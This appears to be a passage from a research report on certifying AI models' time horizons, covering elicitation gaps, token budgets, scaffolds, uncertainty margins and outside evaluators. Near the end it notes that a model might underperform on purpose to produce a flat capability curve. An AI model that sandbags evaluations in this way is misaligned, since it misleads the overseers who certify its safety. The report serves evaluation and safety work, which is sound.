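Most studies of elicitation report scores, not horizons. METR's curve provides the conversion behind the earlier estimates for scaffolds and fine-tuning.

 Taking the log-odds (the natural logarithm of successes over failures, also called the logit) of both sides of that curve gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(log2 h − log2 t)

where P is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. If better elicitation raises the success rate from p to p′ on tasks of the same length, and β doesn't change, then t drops out of the difference:

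d = (logit p′ − logit p) / β

The slope of 0.6 assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to slopes from 0.69 to 0.54.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The logit rises from −2.94 to −0.85, and dividing that rise by a slope of 0.6 gives a gain of 3.5 doublings. The other two slopes give 3.0 and 3.9. A rise from 40% to 65% is also 25 points but gives only 1.7 doublings at a slope of 0.6, so percentage points are a poor unit for a margin.

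The conversion becomes unstable when success rates are near 0% or 100%. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks with two hours per task and 47 with sixteen hours. With a slope of 0.6, that gain equals 2.3 doublings. It would have been 1.6 doublings with 46 successes, 3.5 with 48, and infinite with 49. AISI had the same problem when success rates without its token cap were too high to estimate a horizon.

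The formula also fails when a score averages over tasks of very different lengths. A model with a 60-minute horizon averages 50% on a benchmark split evenly between 7.5-minute and eight-hour tasks. If its horizon doubles twice, the average rises to only 65%, because the short tasks had little room for improvement. The formula converts this rise into 1.1 doublings, about half the real gain.

A slope from METR's tasks may not suit another benchmark, and no single slope fits even all of METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out a jump in success rates between tasks of less than a minute and longer ones. Better elicitation can also change the slope, for instance by removing careless mistakes on short tasks. Some benchmark scores aren't success rates. ARC-AGI-3, for example, compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so the logit of its score can't be converted into hours.

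### Compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is another possible common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed what they call post-training enhancements, such as tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For each one, they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

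1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

For example, Toolformer is a fairly small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, but Toolformer beat it on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5. The table lists a few with their costs.

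| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some benchmarks, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
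| InstructGPT's fine-tuning | Over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

The unit makes gains on unlike benchmarks comparable, and the low costs show why a margin has to consider people who could never afford to train a model. But a certifier with a limit in hours still has to convert it. If the horizon grows in proportion to compute raised to the power γ, then

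d = γ × log2(compute-equivalent gain)

A gain of 5 equals 1.2 doublings if γ is 0.5 and 2.3 if γ is 1. A gain of 20 equals 2.2 or 4.3 doublings, respectively. Without a good estimate of γ, expressing gains in doublings doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because the conversion depends on γ.

The documented gains are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of their figures are lower bounds from cases where a smaller enhanced model beat a larger plain one. Other features of the data push the estimates up. In their comparison for chain-of-thought prompting, the largest model had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it should have. Newer models gave much smaller gains. On some benchmarks more compute hardly helps, so the gain can be huge without meaning much. One calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues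 consider implausible.

The method works least well for agent scaffolds, which matter most for time horizons. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent on tasks that require either. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agent scaffolds with one another instead, but they found little data for this.

METR's 2024 study used a looser version of the same idea. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 improved METR's results about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. But METR had put less work into its GPT-3.5 agents, which probably exaggerated the gap between the two models and made the gain from post-training look too small by comparison.

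Davidson and colleagues also describe a margin that a certifier can convert directly into doublings of the time horizon. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and treated a threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a model reaches 10% success on tasks 3.7 doublings longer than its 50% horizon. If the tasks are about the same length, Anthropic's pass mark therefore included a margin larger than any gain in the table of horizons.

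### Forecasting future enhancements

A survey of past enhancements doesn't show how quickly new ones arrive. In work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) proposed forecasting this, and extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how the compute-equivalent gain grows over time. They were concerned with models whose weights become public or get stolen, since other people can keep adding enhancements to those models for years.

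Their main conclusion was that the data were insufficient. They called their estimates very rough, warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork, and presented it as background for future experiments. They considered it most important to test how well enhancements combine and to measure gains directly on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities.

A forecast that covers several enhancements has to account for how their gains combine. If two techniques each double the horizon, a certifier might allow two doublings for using them together. Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller combined gain, because techniques aimed at the same task probably fix some of the same mistakes. Techniques can also strengthen each other, as when AISI's compaction tool made the extra tokens more useful.

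Later studies have answered parts of this. METR's 2024 experiments measured the combined gain from several scaffold improvements. AISI's 2026 work tested token budgets on a dangerous capability, and METR's scaffold comparisons report measured time horizons. But each compares setups at roughly one point in time. Estimating a growth rate requires following one model on one set of tasks for several years as elicitation improves, and nobody appears to have published such a series.

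Developers' policies haven't established how large the margin should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates how well each framework accounts for post-training enhancements. One framework that mentions a "safety buffer" scored 25% on this criterion. To score higher, it would have needed more detail on the enhancements the developer had tested or the forecasts showing that the buffer was wide enough. The criterion also covers whether a framework separately addresses reasoning models, whose performance often improves with more computing power at the time of use.

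### Why past gains are a biased sample

Researchers write up a new scaffold when it works. If scaffold changes had an average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.39 doublings, and only the improvements were published, the published gains would average 0.31 doublings. Compute-equivalent gains have a further bias. According to Davidson and colleagues, these gains can be calculated only from papers that compare their method with a larger model, and authors are more likely to make that comparison when it favors their method.

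A weak starting point can also inflate a gain. In METR's 2024 study, two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. If METR had started from either of them, the same final agent would have shown a larger improvement than the 8 points METR reported.

The Vivaria pairs are less exposed to this bias, since METR had other reasons to change platforms and reported all five models, including those that did worse after the change. AISI's single model is harder to judge because AISI may have chosen it as a striking example, so the certifier would want the gains for every model in the study.

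Older models often had more room for improvement, so a margin based on their gains would be too large. Some of the highest compute-equivalent gains were measured against plain GPT-3, without instruction tuning. Developers now build instruction tuning, step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so a horizon measured today already includes most of those gains. Davidson and colleagues thought some techniques, such as taking a majority vote among several answers, might give one-time gains and have little left to improve.

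For token budgets the bias is in the opposite direction, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. In AISI's figures, the frontier time horizon doubles every 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens, or about 2.6 times a year. With 50 million tokens the trend is 60% steeper, or about 4.1 doublings a year. The gain from the larger budget therefore grows by about 1.5 doublings a year, and a certifier who applied today's gain of 2.8 doublings to a model released in six months might set the margin almost 0.8 doublings too low. This estimate is rough because the two trends cover slightly different periods.

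That widening occurs across a succession of new models, not as people learn to use one model better. For the same reason, the frontier's doubling time can't serve as a growth rate for elicitation. METR's frontier horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a one-year certificate, these rates would add 1.9, 2.8 or 4.1 doublings. But the certified model's weights stay the same, and if better elicitation alone let old models keep up with the frontier, developers would have little reason to train new ones.

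The frontier's growth rate may still be a loose upper limit on how fast elicitation gains grow on average over several years, but not over a few months, because a single good scaffold could produce a sudden jump.

### A margin that grows with the certificate

A certificate that lasts a year has to cover a year of better elicitation. The simplest rule adds a steady increase to the margin for the day of the test:

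M(τ) = M0 + g × τ

M0 is the margin on the day of the test, τ is the certificate's duration in months, and g is the allowance for growth in doublings per month. The rule also gives the longest certificate that a model with measured horizon H can have under a limit T:

τ = (log2(T / H) − M0) / g

Suppose the limit is 16 hours, the measured horizon is 320 minutes and M0 is 0.81 doublings, the scaffold limit from above. The measured horizon is then 1.58 doublings below the 16-hour limit. Before any allowance for sampling uncertainty, the certificate could last almost eight months if g were 0.1, and less than four if g were 0.2. Both values of g are invented, because no data exist to estimate it well.

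The part of g that comes from cheaper tokens may be easier to estimate than the rest. When token prices fall, users can afford larger token budgets even if nobody invents a better scaffold. At AISI's rate of 0.65 doublings of the horizon per doubling of the budget, halving the price would add about 0.65 doublings to the horizon a cyber attacker could reach with a fixed amount of money. The certifier would need to forecast the price of the certified model, which the provider sets if the model is closed.

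Estimating the rest of g requires repeated tests of the same model. At fixed intervals, a tester would run an unchanged version of the model on the same tasks, using the best elicitation method known at that date, selected on separate development tasks. The tester would also repeat the original setup each time to check whether the provider had changed anything. After following several models, the certifier could apply the prediction formula to their gains after three, six and twelve months. The certifier would then not have to assume steady growth, which is probably wrong if improvements come in jumps or approach a ceiling.

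Retests after short intervals give imprecise estimates of the yearly growth rate. If the difference between two tests has noise of 0.28 doublings, as in the earlier illustration, the standard error of the yearly rate is 1.1 doublings when the retest comes after three months and 0.28 when it comes after a full year. The series would also have to include every retest that found no improvement.

Models often become unavailable before anyone can collect such a series. When METR introduced its new suite, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some were no longer available. A certifier who wants data on growth would therefore have to require continued access to the exact version tested as a condition of the certificate.

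## Adding the margin in a certification decision, and the alternatives

To use an estimated elicitation gap in a decision, a certifier has to combine it with the measured horizon and that horizon's sampling uncertainty. The verdict can depend on how they combine the three and on which past cases they use to estimate the gap.

### The combination rule

In doublings, the upper limit U for H*, the longest horizon the relevant users can reach, is

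log2 U = log2 Ĥ + μ + z·√(σs² + σg²)

Ĥ is the measured horizon, μ is the expected elicitation gap, σs is the standard error from sampling, and σg is the spread of the gap around μ. For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645. The model passes if U is below the limit T.

The expected gap shifts the upper limit by its full amount because it affects every plausible value of H*. If better elicitation adds one doubling on average, the whole range moves up by one doubling. Independent errors partly cancel. The chance that the sampling error and the gap both exceed their own 95% limits is 1 in 400, so adding the two limits together would be too cautious. The rule squares the spreads before adding them because the variances of independent errors add.

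Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, recommend the same treatment for instruments that consistently read too high or too low. They compare it with two shortcuts that combine the bias with the uncertainty under a square root. Treating the bias as one more standard uncertainty makes the interval too wide. Adding the square of the bias to the square of the finished margin makes the interval too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval has less than 80% confidence when the bias is twice the standard uncertainty.

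This method keeps the sign of each bias. Cheating or lenient scoring makes the measured horizon too high, so the certifier subtracts that bias from the expected gap to get μ. Phillips and colleagues never let a correction lower the upper limit below the measured value. They also subtract any overlap between two biases. Suppose a larger token budget and a better scaffold each add one doubling, but 30% to 50% of the scaffold's gain comes from failures that the larger budget also fixes. The certifier would add 1.6 doublings instead of 2, and include a further standard uncertainty of 0.06 under the square root.

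The rule assumes that the sampling error and the error in the gap are independent, but they may be correlated if both come from the same task suite. A suite whose tasks are unusually hard for AI makes the horizon look too short and can also hide gains from better elicitation, because the model fails the tasks either way. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the certifier has to add 2ρσsσg under the root. With perfect correlation, the two 95% limits add in full.

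### A worked decision at 12 hours

Suppose the limit is 12 hours and the model is Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The example only illustrates the arithmetic, because the limit is hypothetical and METR has since corrected its curve fitting.

The upper end of the interval is 1.19 doublings above the estimate, which is 1.96 standard errors in a normal distribution, so σs is 0.61 doublings. With no allowance for elicitation, the one-sided 95% limit is 1.00 doublings above 320 minutes, or about 10.6 hours, and the model passes.

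METR's five moves from Vivaria to Inspect suggest a spread of 0.43 doublings for a change of scaffold. If the expected gap is zero, the calculation becomes

1.645 × √(0.61² + 0.43²) = 1.22 doublings

The upper limit is now about 12.4 hours, so the model narrowly fails. A certifier who instead added the scaffold's own 95% limit (0.71 doublings) to the sampling limit would get about 17 hours. If the errors are independent, that figure is an upper limit with about 99% confidence, which is stricter than the 95% the certifier chose.

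The gain from a larger token budget has a much larger effect. When Lyptus raised the token budget for GPT-5.3 Codex, the horizon grew by 1.76 doublings. Adding those doublings to the sampling limit gives about 36 hours. The second shortcut that Phillips and colleagues reject would give about 22 hours, but if the gain is 1.76 doublings, the true confidence in that figure is only 67%.

The narrow fail at 12.4 hours depends on small choices. The five moves had a mean gain of −0.10 doublings, and using that mean instead of zero gives 11.6 hours, a pass. Zero is the better choice, because users who find that a new scaffold is worse can keep the old one. But the spread of 0.43 also includes noise between runs, which METR's interval already covers. Removing as much noise as in the previous section's illustration gives 11.5 hours, also a pass. The model fails only if the spread is above 0.37 doublings,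 and we can't tell from five pairs whether the true spread is.

### How the choice of past cases decides the verdict

The table applies different past cases to the same measurement. The last two rows assume the budget gain is known exactly, so their limits are too low if the gain varies between models.

| Past cases used | Expected gap | Spread | Upper limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's larger budget for Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 hours | Pass |
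| METR's changes of scaffold | 0 | 0.43 | 12.4 hours | Fail |
| Lyptus's larger budget | 1.76 | 0 | 36 hours | Fail |
| AISI's larger budget at the frontier | 2.8 | 0 | 75 hours | Fail |

The Lyptus figure is a poor match because it covers an increase from 2 to 10 million tokens, and METR had already given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million. Applying Lyptus's average rate only to the range from 8 to 10 million adds 0.24 doublings, for a limit of 12.6 hours, which still fails. But METR's null result with Opus 4.5 itself at 32 million tokens is better evidence for software tasks, though it is much weaker evidence of how a larger budget would help Opus 4.5 attack a network.

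A model could therefore pass certification for software and fail it for cyber, even with the same measured horizon. The certifier should choose the past cases before seeing that horizon. Otherwise, a developer can argue for whichever cases let its model pass.

### The case for a separate margin

METR's error bars don't account for incomplete elicitation, and later work has sometimes shown that a published result was far too low. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two such cases. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported success rates of 5% on one type of software exploit and 24% on another, and Google's Project Zero raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, earlier work had reported success rates of up to 40%, and another team reached 92% with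 GPT-4o after five weeks of elicitation. These cases are good evidence for adding a large margin after a weak first test, but they are less informative about how much capability a competent test would miss.

Supporters of a margin also point out that poor elicitation can only make a model look weaker. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins in decisions. This reasoning holds for the elicitation gap but doesn't account for the errors that make a published horizon too high.

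A stronger reason to add a margin is that a certificate remains in use after the test. Users can later find better scaffolds or, as AISI expects, afford larger token budgets when prices fall. Nobody knows how fast this happens, though, so it supports adding a margin but doesn't help determine its size.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task. A tester therefore can't be sure of having closed the gap between measured and achievable performance, and has to decide how large a gap to accept.

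### The case against

The main objection to adding a margin is that little is left to gain once competent testers have done their work. METR's near tie between Claude Code and ReAct supports this, as does its test of Opus 4.5 with a larger budget. These results are good reasons to expect a small average gap on software tasks, but individual models may still differ from the average. In the worked example, the spread alone was enough to fail the model, even though the expected gap was zero. On cyber tasks, AISI's gains from larger budgets directly contradict the objection.

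The 95% interval for the scaffold spread is wide enough to put the upper limit in the worked example anywhere from about 11 to 25 hours. Critics can object that such sparse data cannot support any number, but leaving out the margin amounts to assuming that the gap is exactly zero, which has even less support. When nobody fully understands a laboratory bias or can reproduce it, the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, recommends reporting the measurement as taken and adjusting its uncertainty. A certifier could likewise publish 320 minutes as the measured horizon and put the doubt about elicitation into the upper limit.

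A more practical problem is counting the same margin twice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends setting thresholds at roughly the level of "substantial" risk, which leaves a margin before the risk becomes "severe". If a regulator believes serious harm begins at 24 hours and sets the limit at 12 to allow for poor elicitation, the limit already includes a twofold margin. A certifier who adds another twofold margin for the same reason effectively applies a 6-hour limit. One remedy, suggested by Phillips and colleagues, is to state the bias, the combined standard uncertainty and the final interval separately. The regulator would need to do the same for the limit.

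A margin also makes a certifier more likely to refuse a safe model. JCGM (2012), an international guide to measurement in conformity tests, calls the distance between a limit and a stricter pass mark a guard band. Without one, a decision based on a measurement very close to the limit can be wrong up to half the time. A guard band lowers the risk of accepting a bad item but raises the risk of rejecting a good one.

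The next table compares three pass marks under the 12-hour limit, using the sampling error for Opus 4.5 throughout. The safe model has an H* of 6 hours, and its testers have found the best setup. The unsafe model has an H* of 24 hours, and its testers have missed 1.76 doublings.

| Allowance | Highest measured horizon that passes | Chance of refusing the safe model | Chance of passing the unsafe model |
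|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 6.0 hours | 50% | 35% |
| Sampling and scaffold spread | 5.1 hours | 64% | 22% |
| Sampling and budget shift | 1.8 hours | Over 99% | Under 1% |

Half of the safe models fail even without an elicitation margin, so much of the problem comes from the small number of long tasks. More tasks would reduce both kinds of error. The budget shift protects well against certifying the unsafe model, but it makes certification almost impossible for a safe one. The safe model's developer has good reason to object if the testers have already tried a large budget.

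According to JCGM, setting the pass mark is a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. In one of the guide's examples, the burden of proof is reversed, and police issue tickets only from a measured 107 km/h, to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken the 100 km/h limit. A regulator who had to prove that a model was dangerous would likewise add a guard band above the 12-hour limit, but a certificate of safety puts the burden on the developer, so the guard band belongs below it.

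### Testing until the horizon stops rising

A certifier can replace part of the margin with a direct test by raising the token budget until the measured horizon levels off. This removes the part of the underestimate caused by a limited token budget, up to the largest budget tested. The test need not be expensive if only long tasks get the extra tokens. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and six runs of each would make 186. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens always cost less than $60, so at those prices the total would be under about $11,200.

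The model also has to use the tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives four agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, a target of 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. If an agent stops before reaching the target, the researchers resume the session. A certifier could do the same with METR's tasks. Otherwise, a flat curve may only show that the agent submitted its work early, as Opus 4.5 sometimes did.

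Even then, the plateau applies only to the scaffold tested. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) covers ten leading models and finds that longer runs eventually stop helping. But it leaves out compaction, which compresses the record of earlier work. AISI's agents had a compaction tool and were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a plateau measured without compaction may disappear once users add it.

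A budget that is enough for one developer's models may be too small for another's. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, agents could send 15, 30 or 50 messages. GPT models tended to level off early, while Claude models gained the most from the higher limits, so the certifier has to repeat the plateau test for each model. For an open-weight model, the result doesn't cover versions that other people fine-tune.

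### Certifying a fixed combination

Another option is to certify only the combination of model, scaffold and token budget that the testers measured. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. A certificate limited to that configuration uses H(m, e) instead of H*, so the elicitation gap no longer matters and only sampling uncertainty and upward errors remain.

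The certificate is useful only if the provider can stop people from using the model in ways it doesn't cover. That is realistic for a closed product, such as a customer-service agent whose operator controls its tools and spending, though the provider loses some flexibility because every new tool or larger budget needs another test. Customers with ordinary programming access can attach their own scaffold. They can also get around a per-session cap by starting a new session with a summary of the work so far, so the provider would need to limit each customer's total use and detect people with several accounts.

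A certificate for a model combined with a specific scaffold does not restrict the developer's own staff, who can run the model in any scaffold. It has almost no value as a safeguard for open weights, because nobody can enforce the combination after the weights are downloaded.

### Expiry dates and retests

An expiry date limits how much the gap can grow after the test but doesn't reduce the gap that exists on the first day. A fixed date is easy to enforce but may come too late. If a much better scaffold appears at a random time during a six-month certificate, people can use it for three months on average before the certificate expires.

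Retests after specific events can shorten that delay. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might define those events. In addition to six-monthly assessments like those in the EU Code, it includes a lighter test after each phase of further training, before the model gets new tools, and whenever effective compute doubles. One version also defines a risk tier by an eight-hour time horizon, meaning 50% success on cyber challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR says the document is an example and does not represent its recommendations.

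These triggers miss scaffolds that outsiders write. Under the EU Code, a major improvement in evaluation methods is also a reason to update the Model Report. A certifier could make this condition more precise by naming a few public scaffolds and rerunning a small set of long tasks whenever one of them changes substantially. If performance on those tasks improves, the certifier would run the full suite.

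When a certificate expires, the provider of a closed model can restrict access. For open weights, the expiry date serves only as a warning that the old result may be out of date.

### Outside teams and bounties

A single team can overlook a simple improvement, so a certifier might pay others to look for one. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research tried this in March 2025 with a prize pool of $7,500. Seven AI agents competed on 20 cyber challenges, and four of them solved 19. The organisers had set the difficulty so that their own older agent would solve about half, but it solved 14.

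One of the four best agents was Palisade's own, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a suitable prompt, so that result doesn't show that outsiders did better than the organisers. A second competition with 62 challenges gives better evidence. An outside team's agent solved 20, while the best of Palisade's three solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required agents to contact external machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. If Palisade had been the only tester, its result would have greatly understated what AI agents could do.

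One of the best teams spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another spent 17, yet both solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first competition. A modest prize can therefore buy useful work, but it can't guarantee that the right people take part. People who profit from a secret method have little reason to reveal it for a few thousand dollars. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build offensive AI, and none accepted, although another startup came forward on its own initiative.

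Bounties mainly reduce the part of the elicitation gap due to scaffolds, prompts and tools. The certifier should run the winning agent on fresh tasks, since picking the best of many entries favours lucky ones. A bounty is especially valuable before an open-weights release, because the developer can still cancel the release. In that case the bounty must also include fine-tuning, which teams can attempt only with secure access to the weights or a training service.

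### Outside evaluators after release

Outside evaluators can continue the search while people are using the model. Measure 3.5 of the EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. The evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safety measures and, where available, the models' written reasoning. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt.

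The measure protects evaluators who report bad news. The developer may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. It also may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, which helps keep the tests useful for later comparisons. But free access doesn't pay for the evaluators' time, and a thorough search for better scaffolds can take months.

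This option can reveal growth in the gap that no test before release could have found, but only after users have had the model for a while, and possibly after some of them have found the same method. The developer of a closed model can then act on the result. Samwald and colleagues list restricting, withdrawing and recalling the model among the possible steps. If the model's weights are open, evaluators can only warn potential victims and help them prepare.

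### Margins that depend on the quality of the test

A certifier can combine these options with a margin by using a smaller margin after a better test. The EU Code contains a qualitative version of this idea. A developer that searches properly for qualified outside evaluators before release and finds none must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The table gives an example for a model with a measured horizon of 320 minutes and the same sampling error as before. The spread of 0.2 in the first row is a guess at how much spread remains after testers have tried several scaffolds. The expected gap in the third row assumes users have a budget of 50 million tokens and uses AISI's cyber rate of 0.65 doublings of the horizon per doubling of the budget.

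| Quality of the test | Expected gap | Spread | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon flat up to the users' budget, several scaffolds tried | 0 | 0.2 | 11.0 hours |
| Horizon flat up to the users' budget, one competent scaffold | 0 | 0.43 | 12.4 hours |
| Horizon still rising at a cap of 8 million tokens, one competent scaffold | 1.72 | 0.43 | 41 hours |
| Scaffold or budget unknown | No estimate | No estimate | No certificate |

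With a 12-hour limit, only the best test leads to a pass. A developer whose model is in the third row has a strong reason to pay for longer runs. If the horizon stays flat, the expected gap falls to zero. If it rises, the new measurement replaces a forecast that came from other models. Developers can therefore reduce the margin by providing better evidence, which answers part of the complaint about refusing safe models.

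The developer could also try to produce a flat curve with little effort, for instance by using a scaffold that loses track of long tasks. To qualify for the first row, the test should therefore resume agents that stop early, preserve their memory, and let the certifier read failed runs. The certifier also needs separate evidence that the model was not underperforming on purpose, since a model that does so can produce a flat curve in any scaffold.

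Even the first row applies only to the day of the test. A closed model can have a short certificate with a small allowance for later gains, but for open weights the allowance has no natural end date. At the previous section's invented rate of 0.1 doublings a month, the time horizon would rise from 320 minutes to the 12-hour limit in about a year. To certify open weights at this limit, the certifier would need evidence that the gains will level off before the horizon reaches it.
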